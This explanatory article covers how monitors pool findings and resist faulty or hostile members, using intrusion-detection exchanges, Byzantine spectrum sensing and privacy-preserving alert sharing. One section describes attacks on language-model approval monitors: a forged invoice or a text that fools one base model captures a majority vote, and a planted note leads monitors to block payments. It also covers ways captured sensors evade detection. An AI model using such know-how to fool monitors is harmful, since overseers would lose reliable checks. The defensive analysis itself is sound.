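# How AI monitors pool what they detect, and what happens when some of them are wrong or hostile

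## What monitors share, who combines it, and how a monitor can fail

In collaborative monitoring, several organisations, or several programs inside one organisation, watch for the same kind of trouble and pool what they detect. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a university each run an intrusion detection system, a program that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when something looks like a break-in. One night the same attacker probes all three from the same internet address, a few minutes apart. At each site the probes are too faint to stand out from normal traffic. Anyone who compared the three sets of logs would see that one attacker was probing each site in turn, but nobody can compare them because the hospital's logs contain traces of patient data, the bank's lawyers have forbidden disclosure, and the university would rather not show outsiders which attacks its detectors miss.

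Attackers like this one were already common twenty years ago. Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, studied logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems in the United States and Europe. On an average day, one system saw about 1,500 attacking addresses that also appeared at another network, and 6,000 that did not. The shared addresses were a fifth of the total but produced 40% of all alerts. More than three-quarters of the time, the attacker reached the next network within ten minutes, so a weekly list of bad addresses would have come too late. The count leaves out attackers who changed address between networks.

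Organizations also have real reasons not to share their logs. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) warn in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, that shared logs can expose personal data and let attackers learn what the defenders can detect, after which the attackers change their methods. *TRIDEnT* (2019), a proposal for rewarding companies that share alerts, adds that distrust makes members worry more about privacy and lowers their confidence in what they receive.

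So the three organisations pass on *findings*, which are smaller than their logs. A *monitor* is the program that produces findings, its *target* is whatever it watches, and a *coordinator* is a party that collects and combines findings. A monitor makes a *missed detection* when it fails to report a problem, and raises a *false alarm* when it reports a problem that doesn't exist.

### What a finding can contain

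The simplest finding a monitor can share is a yes or no. The bank asks whether the others have had trouble from a certain address, and the hospital answers yes. The bank doesn't learn when or how the trouble happened, or which machine it affected. It also has few ways to check the answer beyond comparing it with its own verdict or tracking how often the hospital turns out to be right.

A score also shows how suspicious the monitor rates the address, say 0.55 or 0.98, so a coordinator can combine two moderate scores into an alarm. Scores from different detectors may not be comparable, since one detector's 0.9 may be another's 0.6. Scores also give a dishonest member more influence, because one extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones if the coordinator averages them.

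An alert record describes a single event: its time, the source address, the kind of attack, and perhaps the port. The recipient can partly check the record by searching its own logs for the same address. The record need not be long. When Katti and colleagues worked out which networks shared attackers, adding the port and alert type to the time and source address barely changed the result. Members who consider even the address too sensitive to share can replace it with a hash, a scrambled code that matches another only if the originals match. *Collaborative Security*, a survey of 44 such systems by Meng, Liu and colleagues (2015), rates hashing high for privacy and low for accuracy. The recipient can still match identical addresses, but can no longer tell when two addresses belong to the same block.

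A feature map is an array of numbers that a neural network computes between receiving its input and reaching its verdict. The network behind a car's camera, for example, turns an image into a grid of numbers that encode edges, surfaces and likely objects. A second car can feed that grid into the later stages of its own network, and may then find a pedestrian whom the first car's network missed. The network's design affects how much of the original image somebody could rebuild from the grid. The recipient cannot easily check the grid, because no person can read the numbers and a doctored grid looks much like any other. Its best test is to compare the grid with its own where the two views overlap. Meng and colleagues saw a similar advantage in sharing half-processed findings from intrusion detectors and spam filters. Recipients can still recognise a new attack in these findings, which they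 cannot do from a finished verdict, and the sender can first remove whatever identifies people. Only eight of the 44 systems worked this way, while 25 shared finished results and 13 shared raw data, with a little overlap between the groups.

In federated learning, several data holders train one model together, which gives them all a better detector. Each member computes from its own records how the model's parameters should change, and sends only that change, called a model update, to a coordinator. The update doesn't describe any single event, but it depends on the member's records, so the coordinator may learn something about them. The coordinator can compare the updates with one another or try the resulting model on test data, but it cannot check an update against the records. Comparing updates can also mislead it, because an honest member that sees unusual attacks will send an unusual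 update. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes sending false updates as one way to take control of a model.

A total computed under encryption does not fit on this scale from less to more revealing, because it is a way of adding up findings while hiding each one from everybody, the coordinator included. Suppose the three organisations want to know only how many probes they saw altogether. The hospital saw 4, the bank 0 and the university 9. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one of the two adds to its count and the other subtracts. The hospital and the bank pick 52, the hospital and the university 31, the bank and the university 8. The reports then look like this:

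- hospital: 4 + 52 + 31 = 87
- bank: 0 − 52 + 8 = −44
- university: 9 − 31 − 8 = −30

The coordinator adds the three reports and gets 13, the true total, because every random number is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use far larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single report reveals nothing. Engineers call this method secure aggregation. It also hides false reports. If the university adds 900 to its count, the total is 913 and nobody can tell who inflated it. It also doesn't protect a member from the others acting together. The hospital and the bank can subtract their own counts, 4 and 0, from the total to get the university's 9. The combined result may leak information too. NIST points out that even when cryptography protects the data throughout training, people who query the finished model may be able to extract information about those data.

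### Coordinators and peers

In a central arrangement, every monitor reports to one coordinator, which can correlate everything the members are willing to send. Meng and colleagues rate this high for accuracy and low for scalability, since the coordinator's load rises with every new member. These ratings are the surveyors' judgement rather than measurements. The coordinator is also an obvious target, and *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) notes that detection data is lost if an attacker brings it down. Internet providers also hesitate to show one another their customers' data. According to *A Review of Performance, Energy and Privacy of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2018), a central repository solves that problem only if it can assure them that it will neither misuse the data nor pass it on.

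In a peer network, monitors exchange findings directly, without a central coordinator. *A Distributed Sequential Algorithm for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2010) describes a version in which a detector that cannot classify an alert sends it to a set of acquaintances, which return their evaluations. No single failure stops such a network, but each member has only part of the information, and if every member communicates with every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the membership. A dishonest member can also give contradictory answers to different peers, which it could not do if all reports went to a single coordinator. Of the 44 systems that Meng and colleagues surveyed, 20 were peer networks, 14 had a central coordinator, and ten combined the two designs, using layers of monitors or local clusters.

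Katti and colleagues proposed their own mixture. A trusted body would receive only times and source addresses, work out which networks attract the same attackers, and introduce those networks to one another so they could exchange alerts directly. In the logs, such a group had four to six members and stayed the same for the one to three months covered by the data. That is long enough for members to settle questions of trust by contract.

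### Repeated evidence and new evidence

The value of a second monitor's finding depends on what that monitor looked at. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) describes three language models that check whether a company should pay an invoice, all by reading the same invoice e-mail. An attacker who forges the e-mail fools all three, so their three approvals are worth no more than one. Additional monitors can catch each other's reading mistakes, but they can't catch an error in the one document they all rely on.

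Statistics gives the loss a size. Suppose *n* monitors produce scores whose errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two monitors have correlation ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the *n* scores is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent monitors. At ρ = 0, a hundred monitors count as a hundred. At ρ = 0.5 they count as slightly fewer than two.

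The hospital, the bank and the university have overlapping evidence because some attackers visit all of them, while others visit only one. Some of this overlap is redundant, but it lets one member confirm or contradict another, and an alert from the bank helps the hospital only if the same attacker is heading there too. Katti and colleagues found that a network could get almost the same benefit from exchanging alerts with its own group of four to six as with all 1,700.

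Other monitors watch separate parts of one target, such as different stretches of a road or different offices of a company. Each monitor adds findings the others don't have, and together they can expose an attack that sends one harmless-looking probe to each part. But if one monitor sends a false report, the others can't contradict it because they didn't watch that part.

A coordinator must recognise repeated reports before it can discount them, and privacy makes this harder. Some organisations share only on condition that their reports stay anonymous. Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients who cannot trace reports to their origin may be unable to confirm that matching reports come from independent sources.

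### How a monitor goes wrong

An *unreliable* monitor makes unintended mistakes because of noise, poor training or a breakdown. A *fooled* monitor works as designed but reports wrongly because somebody has manipulated its input, as with the three invoice readers. Zanolini also uses the word for honest mistakes. A *Byzantine* monitor may report anything, including different things to different parties. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack, but a Byzantine monitor need not be hostile. A broken circuit that sends out inconsistent signals also qualifies.

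Better training or a new sensor repairs an unreliable monitor but does little for a fooled one that keeps reading the same forged document. A fooled monitor needs a second source of evidence, and expelling it would remove an honest member because of someone else's forgery. A designer cannot assume any good behaviour from a Byzantine monitor, so a scheme that withstands a given number of Byzantine monitors also withstands the same number of unreliable or fooled ones.

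In *collusion*, several bad participants coordinate their false reports, for instance by confirming one another's. A single attacker can get much the same effect by joining under many names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Meng and colleagues describe a possible case in which the invented members spread a rumour that an intruder has compromised an honest system, and enough of the other members believe it that they expel that system. The attacker can then target another. An authority can make this harder by vetting newcomers and issuing each a cryptographic certificate, but somebody has to maintain the authority, and the work increases with the membership.

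### What a bad participant is after

Suppose the attacker has taken over the university's monitor. He may try to hide a real event by keeping the monitor silent about his address. Or he may try to raise a false alarm by having it report the hospital's drug supplier as a source of attacks, so that the hospital and the bank cut the supplier off. The rule for combining findings determines which is easier. If one report out of three is enough for an alarm, he can raise false alarms on his own but cannot hide anything that the other monitors noticed. If all three must agree, he can hide any event but cannot raise a false alarm alone.

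The two aims may also require fooling different monitors. In Zanolini's payment example, a forged invoice leads a monitor to approve a fraud, but it affects only the monitors that read it. A planted note that the supplier is under investigation can lead any monitor that sees and follows it to block a proper payment, whatever else that monitor reads.

The attacker may instead want to learn what the other monitors detect. The university's monitor then sends accurate reports, and he learns from what comes back which of his addresses the others have noticed and which of his methods set off no alert. Weighing or discarding reports doesn't stop him, because his reports are true. Sharing less limits what he learns, but the monitors then detect somewhat less.

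NIST similarly sorts the goals of attackers on machine-learning systems into breaches of integrity, availability and privacy. Hiding an event breaches integrity, as does a false alarm aimed at a particular victim. A flood of false alarms that overwhelms the staff is closer to an attack on availability.

### Who can fail together

Designers usually describe a scheme's strength by how many bad monitors it can tolerate, *f* out of *n*. Relying on that number means assuming that no single cause, whether an attacker's trick or a shared defect, affects more than *f* monitors at once.

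Researchers in distributed computing state the assumption more exactly with a *fail-prone system*, a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together. Zanolini applies it to AI monitors. The list determines whether any rule for combining yes-or-no findings can work. Suppose that two sets on it, A and B, together include every monitor, and that all of A reports an attack while all the rest report that nothing is wrong. A may have failed and there is no attack, or the others, which all belong to B, may have failed and there is one. The coordinator receives identical findings in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. If the list allows any *f* monitors to fail together, two sets can cover all *n* monitors once *f* reaches half of *n*, which is the reason for the familiar requirement of an honest majority.

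An attacker can capture a majority of monitors with just two attacks if the monitors share base models and sources of evidence. Zanolini considers nine monitors, made by running three base models on each of three sources. If monitors failed one at a time, a majority vote would withstand any four failures. But an attacker who poisons one source fools the three monitors that read it, and a text that fools one base model fools the three monitors that use it. One monitor belongs to both groups, so the attacker controls five of the nine votes. A rule that considered which monitors approved, and not only how many, could still have withheld approval.

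Designers can list which monitors might fail together by looking at what they share, such as a base model, a document or an operator. They may still miss something, and fake identities can make even the number of members unreliable. One person who has registered five of nine names can defeat a scheme that withstands any four bad members.

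## Radio sensors that vote on whether a channel is in use

When each monitor sends only a yes or no, the coordinator gets very little information from it, but the damage from bad monitors is easy to calculate. Radio engineers have done this calculation for cooperative spectrum sensing, in which several receivers judge whether a licensed transmitter is using a channel. Each receiver sends its decision as one bit, 1 for busy and 0 for idle.

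Licence holders leave many of their frequencies idle much of the time. Other radios could use them if they stayed silent whenever the licence holder transmitted. Each of these radios has a sensor that averages the energy it receives over a short interval and votes 1 if the average exceeds a threshold. A single sensor is unreliable because noise can push the average over the threshold when the channel is idle, and a building can block the licence holder's signal. Sensors elsewhere may still pick up the signal, so a coordinator uses all the votes to decide whether the channel is in use. The radios interfere with the licence holder if the coordinator misses a transmission, while a false alarm leaves a free channel unused, which would benefit an attacker who wants the channel for himself.

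### Counting the votes

Under the *k*-of-*n* rule, the coordinator declares the channel busy when at least *k* of the *n* sensors vote 1. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, give the formula for identical sensors that err independently. If each votes 1 with probability *P*, the chance of at least *k* such votes is the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of

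C(*n*, *i*) × *P*^*i* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* sensors out of *n*. Putting in a sensor's detection rate gives the detection rate of the whole group, and putting in its false-alarm rate gives the group's false-alarm rate.

Take five sensors that each detect 80% of transmissions and raise a false alarm on 10% of idle intervals, with a majority, three votes, needed for a decision. The group's rates are:

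- detection: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94.2%
- false alarms: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.9%

The group detects more transmissions than any single sensor and raises fewer false alarms. With *k* = 1, it would detect 99.97% of transmissions but raise false alarms on 41% of idle intervals. With *k* = 5, it would almost never raise a false alarm but would detect only a third of transmissions.

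Now suppose an attacker controls one sensor and always makes it vote wrongly. When the channel is busy, three of the four honest sensors have to detect the signal. When it is idle, two honest mistakes are enough for a false alarm:

- detection: 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 81.9%
- false alarms: 6 × 0.1² × 0.9² + 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 5.2%

With two such sensors, the group detects a signal only if all three honest sensors do, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. A false alarm takes only one mistaken honest sensor, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Three such sensors always outvote the two honest ones and so decide every outcome.

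To vote wrongly every time, an attacker must know the truth. Kailkhura and colleagues say that this is obviously not so in practice and that the assumption only gives a bound. Ni, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *On the Performance Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, defend it as a normal worst case, since an attacker could set up sensors of his own. A weaker attacker only reverses whatever verdict his captured sensor reaches, and is sometimes right by accident. The same arithmetic covers him:

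| Captured sensors out of five | Always wrong: detection | Always wrong: false alarms | Verdict reversed: detection | Verdict reversed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 5.2% | 85.0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 27.1% | 65.4% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 34.6% | 77.5% |

With three reversed sensors, the majority is wrong more often than right. A coordinator with this information could report the opposite of every result, and would then perform exactly as well as it would with two reversed sensors.

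All these figures assume that the sensors err independently of one another, given whether the channel is in use. Suppose instead that a passing obstacle hides the transmitter from all five sensors a tenth of the time, during which they vote 1 only by false alarm. If each sensor detects 87.8% of transmissions the rest of the time, it still detects 80% overall. But the group detects only 88.7%, so it misses nearly twice as many transmissions as before, even without an attacker.

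### Weighting the votes

Some sensors are better than others, and a plain count ignores this. The Chair-Varshney rule, named after two engineers, weights each vote by its log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the vote is on a busy channel than on an idle one. A sensor with detection rate *P*d and false-alarm rate *P*f adds

- ln(*P*d / *P*f) to the total if it votes 1
- ln((1 − *P*d) / (1 − *P*f)) if it votes 0

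The coordinator declares the channel busy if the total exceeds a threshold. For the sensors in the example, a 1 adds ln 8 = 2.08 and a 0 adds ln(0.2 / 0.9) = −1.50, so three votes against two total 3.23 and two against three total −0.35. If the channel is busy half the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is zero and the rule is a majority vote. If the channel is busy more than 59% of the time, the threshold falls below −0.35 and two votes are enough. A sensor with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would add 4.55 for a 1, slightly more than three ordinary sensors would subtract by voting 0.

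*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which no other rule can beat this one. The votes must be independent given the state of the channel, and the coordinator must have both rates for every sensor and the probability that a vote arrives garbled. If the radio link flips one vote in ten, the example sensor's effective rates become 74% and 18%, and the weight of a 1 drops from 2.08 to 1.41.

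Engineers can calculate a sensor's false-alarm rate from its threshold and the noise. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) points out that the detection rate is harder to calculate because it depends on the event being detected. The same sensor will detect a strong transmitter much more often than a faint one. Designers either use combining rules that ignore the sensors' quality or estimate the detection rate. Some newer systems learn the combining rule from data, but Abdelkader and colleagues still list robustness to missing reports and changing radio conditions as open problems.

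A captured sensor also makes the weights unreliable. If the coordinator weights it as the sensor with 95% detection, its false vote counts more than twice as much as an ordinary vote.

### The point at which votes carry no information

How many captured sensors make the votes worthless, however cleverly the coordinator combines them? Suppose a fraction *a* of the sensors is compromised, and that these change a 0 to a 1 with probability *p* and a 1 to a 0 with probability *q*. The coordinator doesn't know which sensors they are, so to it each sensor is compromised with probability *a*. If an honest sensor votes 1 with probability *x*, the coordinator receives a 1 with probability

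(1 − *a*)*x* + *a*[(1 − *q*)*x* + *p*(1 − *x*)] = *ap* + *x*[1 − *a*(*p* + *q*)].

On a busy channel *x* is *P*d, and on an idle one it is *P*f. Subtracting the two cases removes the term *ap* and leaves a gap of

(*P*d − *P*f) × [1 − *a*(*p* + *q*)].

The coordinator relies on this gap, because a vote that is equally likely on a busy and an idle channel doesn't help it tell the two apart. The gap closes when *a* = 1/(*p* + *q*). If the compromised sensors reverse every verdict, so that *p* = *q* = 1, compromising half the sensors is enough to close it. Once the gap closes, every combination of votes is equally likely in both cases, because the votes are independent, and the coordinator can only guess from how often the channel is usually busy. Kailkhura and colleagues call a coordinator in this position blind.

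In the example the honest gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It shrinks to 0.42 when a fifth of the sensors are reversed, to 0.14 with two fifths and to zero with half. Beyond half it turns negative, and a coordinator that knows this can read the votes backwards, so an attacker who holds more than half does better to flip less often. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, prove that for large groups reversing every vote is the strongest attack below one half, while above it any flipping rates that satisfy *a*(*p* + *q*) = 1 make the votes useless to the coordinator. They also show that a designer who knows only an upper limit on the number of compromised sensors can build a rule for that limit, and its errors will shrink at least as fast with group size if fewer sensors are compromised.

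Reversing every vote isn't always the best strategy for an attacker who cannot blind the coordinator and doesn't know its rule. In their 2013 paper, Kailkhura and colleagues assume that such an attacker tries to maximise the error rate of individual votes. For the sensors in the example, the attacker should always vote 1 if the channel is idle more than eight times as often as it is busy, because a vote of 1 is wrong in every idle interval and those intervals are then much more common.

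Better radio links do not move the blinding point. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, studied moving sensors whose votes pass through relays, with electronically adjustable reflecting panels to strengthen the signal. Sensing conditions change quickly in such a network, but an attacker does not need to track them, because in their analysis and simulations the damage depends mainly on the share of compromised sensors. The reason is in the formula for the gap, where poor sensing reduces *P*d − *P*f and a noisy link multiplies the gap by a further factor, but neither enters the bracket that has to reach zero. Zhang and colleagues assume a rather well-informed coordinator, which is given the share of compromised sensors and their flipping rates, though not their identities.

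A compromised relay can falsify the votes it forwards as well as its own. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2013) shows that the attacker then needs to *cover* half the sensors, where a sensor is covered if it is compromised or its vote passes through a compromised sensor. For example, suppose two sensors report directly to the coordinator, four report through those two, and eight report through those four. Each of the top two covers itself and six others, which is half of the 14, so capturing either one is enough. This result assumes that the coordinator cannot tell which route a vote took, either because the sensors omit that information to save energy or because the attacker can forge it.

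### Sending more than one bit

A sensor could report the energy it measured, either as one of four or eight levels or as an exact value. Abdelkader and colleagues explain that this extra detail improves detection, especially when the signal is weak, but uses more bandwidth and battery power. As a compromise, some sensors stay silent when their measurement doesn't clearly show whether the channel is in use.

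Finer reports may also make the coordinator harder to blind. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, consider sensors that send one of *M* symbols and an attacker who doesn't know which measurements each symbol stands for. The best he can do is to replace the true symbol with one of the others at random. If an honest sensor sends a certain symbol with probability *u*, the coordinator receives it with probability

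(1 − *a*)*u* + *a*(1 − *u*)/(*M* − 1).

The two effects of *u* cancel when *a* = (*M* − 1)/*M*. This value is 50% for one bit, 75% for two bits (four symbols), 87.5% for three bits, and 99.6% for eight bits.

These percentages depend heavily on the attacker not knowing the order of the energy levels. Suppose that sensors report one of four levels, and that on a busy channel the levels from lowest to highest have probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. On an idle channel, these probabilities are reversed. An attacker who knows the order can reverse the reports, sending the highest level in place of the lowest and so on. If half the sensors do this, the coordinator receives the four levels with probabilities of 27.5%, 22.5%, 22.5% and 27.5% whether the channel is busy or idle, so half the sensors are enough to blind it after all. Adding more levels wouldn't help if the two sets of probabilities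 remained mirror images. Anyone who captures a sensor can probably watch what it sends when a signal is strong, so designers would be unwise to count on the higher figures.

### Finding the liars in their records

The blinding result applies to a coordinator that cannot tell good sensors from bad, but over many rounds it may learn to. If it knows that the channel is busy 30% of the time, and that an honest sensor votes 1 in 80% of busy rounds and 10% of idle ones, then an honest sensor should vote 1 in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of rounds. A sensor that reverses every verdict will vote 1 in 69%. A hundred independent rounds are more than enough to tell the two apart. This works however many sensors are lying, because the coordinator compares each sensor's record with the calculated rate and not with the other sensors.

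Nadendla and colleagues describe a scheme by Vempaty and colleagues in which the coordinator learns how each sensor behaves, labels as Byzantine those that depart far from known honest behaviour, and adapts its combining rule accordingly. The coordinator can then use even a sensor that reliably reverses its verdict, by flipping its votes. Rawat and colleagues instead proposed counting how often each sensor disagrees with the coordinator's own decisions. This test works only if most sensors are honest. When three of five sensors reverse their verdicts, most majority decisions are wrong, and the two honest sensors disagree with those decisions more often than the three captured ones do.

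Even comparing sensors with a calculated standard can fail. If sensors detect 90% of transmissions with 10% false alarms, and the channel is busy exactly half the time, then half of an honest sensor's votes will be 1s, and so will half of a reversed sensor's. The coordinator can still sort the sensors into two groups by which ones tend to agree. But each group's record looks just like the other's with the 0s and 1s swapped, so the coordinator can't tell from the votes which group is honest.

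An attacker can also create this ambiguity on purpose. On the channel that is busy 30% of the time, the captured sensors could share an invented timetable that is also busy 30% of the time, and vote as honest sensors would if it were true. In 31% of rounds, each would then vote 1, and it would agree with its accomplices exactly as often as honest sensors agree with one another. These votes are unrelated to the truth, so each does less harm than a reversed vote. But no statistical test on the votes alone can expose the captured sensors, and if they are the majority, a coordinator that trusts the larger group will follow the invented timetable.

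When most of the sensors are lying, a coordinator can identify them only if it knows how honest sensors behave and the liars fail to imitate them. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as its own trusted receiver or rounds in which it already knows whether the channel is in use. Some alert exchanges also test their members with cases whose answers they already know.

Attackers may also change their behaviour once they know how the coordinator looks for them. *When Attackers Meet AI* (2019) criticises defences based on past reports for assuming that an attacker sticks to a fixed strategy. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, treats the attacker and coordinator as players who respond to each other. In one set of simulations with 20 sensors, six Byzantine, the two sides settle on fixed strategies. With eight, no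 pair of fixed strategies is stable, and each side does best by choosing at random among several.

### Detecting the moment of change

A radio using an idle channel mainly needs to know when the licence holder returns. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A stream of measurements starts to follow a different pattern at an unknown time, and the aim is to detect the change soon afterwards without too many false alarms.

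A common tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total that adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new measurement and resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With the example's one-bit verdicts, a 1 adds 2.08 and a 0 subtracts 1.50. If the alarm threshold is 6, three 1s in a row trigger the alarm, and so does the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which takes the total through 2.08, 4.16, 2.65 and 4.73 to 6.81. On an idle channel, frequent 0s keep bringing the total back to zero. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

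Most work on networks of such detectors assumed that sensors report truthfully. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) dropped this assumption and proposed a scheme that needs little computation and communication, then a version that uses groups of sensors to shorten the delay. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) allows for several compromised sensors and for changes that only some of the honest sensors can detect, such as a weak transmitter starting up at one end of a city. Its schemes compute a CUSUM at each sensor and depend on a number *L* between one and the total number of sensors.

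Suppose the coordinator raises the alarm once *L* sensors have crossed their thresholds. If three of ten sensors are compromised, *L* must be at least four, or those three could raise a false alarm by themselves. But if only three honest sensors are close enough to detect the transmitter, the compromised ones can stay silent and delay the alarm until a distant sensor crosses its threshold by chance. To prevent such false alarms and still be sure of a timely alarm, the coordinator needs more honest sensors in range than there are compromised sensors in the whole network.

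Compromised sensors can also fabricate entire streams of measurements. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) describes an attack in which they imitate post-change data before the change happens and pre-change data afterwards. Suppose that five of ten sensors do this on an idle channel. From the start, five streams look busy and five look idle, as they would if the transmitter had been on all along and the other five sensors were compromised. As with yes-or-no findings, no rule can be right in both cases once half the monitors may be compromised. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the two cases look the same for as long as the channel doesn't change.

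## Internet alert exchanges and the reputation of their members

Unlike a vote on a radio channel, which reveals almost nothing about the sensor that cast it, an alert from a company's firewall can reveal which machines the company runs, whom it deals with and which attacks it fails to notice. Internet alert exchanges collect such alerts from thousands of members, most of them strangers to one another. Members want protection from the people who read the alerts, some of whom are attackers, while readers want protection from members who send false alerts. Providing both is hard because an exchange that hides who sent an alert cannot hold the sender to account.

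DShield is a public exchange that pools alerts from volunteers. Lincoln, Porras and Shmatikov (2004), in *Privacy-Preserving Sharing and Correlation of Security Alerts*, report that in April 2003 it had about 41,000 registered participants, of whom about 2,000 sent alerts regularly, for a total of 5 to 10 million a day. On one busier day, 1,416 sensors sent 19.1 million alerts. A single firewall, apparently under a flooding attack, sent more than 7 million of them, while the median sensor sent 177. Ranking threats by the number of alerts would have let that one firewall outweigh almost everybody else, so it is safer to count how many members report the same thing.

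### What an alert reveals

A firewall alert gives the time, the source of the traffic, its destination address and port, the make and serial number of the firewall, and whether the firewall let the traffic through. An intrusion detector adds the type of attack and sometimes a piece of the traffic. Antivirus software reports which file was infected and what action the software took.

The destination address belongs to a machine inside the member's network, and anyone who collects enough of these addresses can partly map that network. The source address usually belongs to the attacker, but it can also belong to an infected machine inside the network, or to a business partner whose ordinary traffic set off a badly written rule. Captured traffic may contain e-mail addresses or fragments of documents. The sensor's make and the type of attack together show what the member can detect. One of the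 sample antivirus alerts in Lincoln and colleagues' paper ends with the words "Left alone", so any reader would know that the infected file was still there.

### Hashes and keys

A plain hash does not protect internet addresses well, although the survey of 44 systems mentioned earlier rated hashing high for privacy. Anyone can compute the hash of any address, and the common type of address has 32 bits, so there are only about 4.3 billion to try. An attacker can hash them all, store the results in a table and look up every code the exchange publishes. Lincoln and colleagues needed about 34 seconds on a 1.4 GHz Pentium III to hash the two addresses in each of a million alerts. At that speed, the complete table would take less than a day. An attacker interested in one company's network has only 256 or 65,536 addresses to try, which would take about a second at most.

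Ordinary encryption hides too much, because a secure cipher turns the same address into a different code each time, so the exchange can no longer see that two members met the same attacker. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key shared by the members, fails if an attacker joins the exchange. He receives the key along with everyone else, and can then build his table and read the addresses in all the other members' alerts. Lincoln and colleagues also rejected computing the matches jointly under encryption, because millions of alerts a day would require too much computation.

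Their own scheme uses both kinds of hash. Each member hashes the addresses in its own network with a secret key, and all other addresses with the plain public function. Suppose an outside attacker probes the hospital and the university. Both hash his address with the public function and get the same code, so the repository can match their alerts. The hospital hashes the address of the machine he probed with its secret key, so nobody else can look it up.

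Suppose an infected hospital machine attacks the bank and the university. Both are outsiders to the hospital, so they use the public function and their alerts match. The hospital's own alerts about that machine won't match theirs. Lincoln and colleagues accept this loss because they mainly want to detect large outbreaks, which plenty of other members will report.

Before sending an alert, the member also deletes the captured traffic, the file name and the outcome, identifies the sensor only by its make, and rounds the time to the minute. It keeps ports and attack types because the exchange needs them to recognise outbreaks.

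Whoever runs the repository can still use a complete table to look up the addresses under the plain hash, including those of a member's business partners. The repository can hide them from outside readers by hashing every code again with its own key, but this does not protect them from a corrupt operator. For members who fear a corrupt operator, Lincoln and colleagues suggest a chain of relays, which they analysed but did not build. Each relay either passes an alert to another relay at random or delivers it to a repository. By their formulas, if an attacker controls 10 of 100 relays and each relay passes an alert to another relay three times out of four, an alert travels five steps on average. When an alert reaches one of the attacker's relays, the site that handed it over is the true sender only a third of the time.

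### Using the exchange to find the sensors

In a probe-response attack, the attacker sends probes he can recognise later and watches the exchange for alerts about them. If one appears, he knows that a sensor was watching the address he probed. *Security Against Probe-Response Attacks in Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Shmatikov and Wang, 2007) distinguishes two uses for this. The attacker may be looking for hidden sensors, such as those that watch unused addresses for spreading malware, so that his real attack can avoid them. Or he may already know that a bank has sensors and want to learn which products it uses and what they miss. Hashing the addresses prevents neither use, because the attacker can recognise his probes by any detail that members need to match their alerts.

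A repository can make this harder by publishing only alerts that many members have sent. The attacker can respond by submitting fake copies of the alert he expects, to push the real one over the threshold. Lincoln and colleagues therefore vary the threshold at random. If the nominal threshold is 20, the repository draws a number between 18 and 22. If more alerts than that arrive, it publishes only the number it drew. An attacker who submits 20 fakes and sees 20 alerts published can't tell whether his target added a twenty-first. The repository could also wait weeks or months before publishing, but its alerts would then be useful only for studying trends.

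Shmatikov and Wang did without a repository, since an attacker who captures it sees everything. In their network, a monitor that detects an attack usually stays quiet. It flips one or more weighted coins, which in the main simulation come up heads 15% of the time, and for each head it sends an alert to a randomly chosen peer. The alert carries a random number that stands for the monitor without identifying it. The peer counts how many different numbers, *k*, it has received for the same attack, and then decides whether to pass the alert on:

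- A peer that has not seen the attack itself forwards nothing until *k* reaches 5. From then on, it forwards each copy with probability 0.7.
- A peer that has seen the attack forwards each copy with probability 1.23^(*k* − 5), which is 44% for *k* = 1, 66% for *k* = 3 and 100% from *k* = 5.

Reports of a rare event therefore tend to die out, while reports of a common one multiply until they reach everybody.

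In simulations with 500 monitors, an attacker who controlled half of them and probed a single target had a 7.5% chance of seeing the resulting alert, because the target had a 15% chance of sending one and the alert had a 50% chance of going to a monitor he controlled. Probing more targets improved his chances. With 50 targets, he saw a response 2% of the time if he controlled one monitor and 40% of the time if he controlled 25, but a response showed him only that at least one of the 50 was watching.

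If the monitors' addresses are secret, peers have to pass alerts along without knowing where the recipient is, and a captured monitor along the route could read them. Shmatikov and Wang split each alert into two random-looking parts that travel by different routes, so only someone who intercepts both can read it. Their network with secret membership protected the monitors slightly less well against probes than one with public membership.

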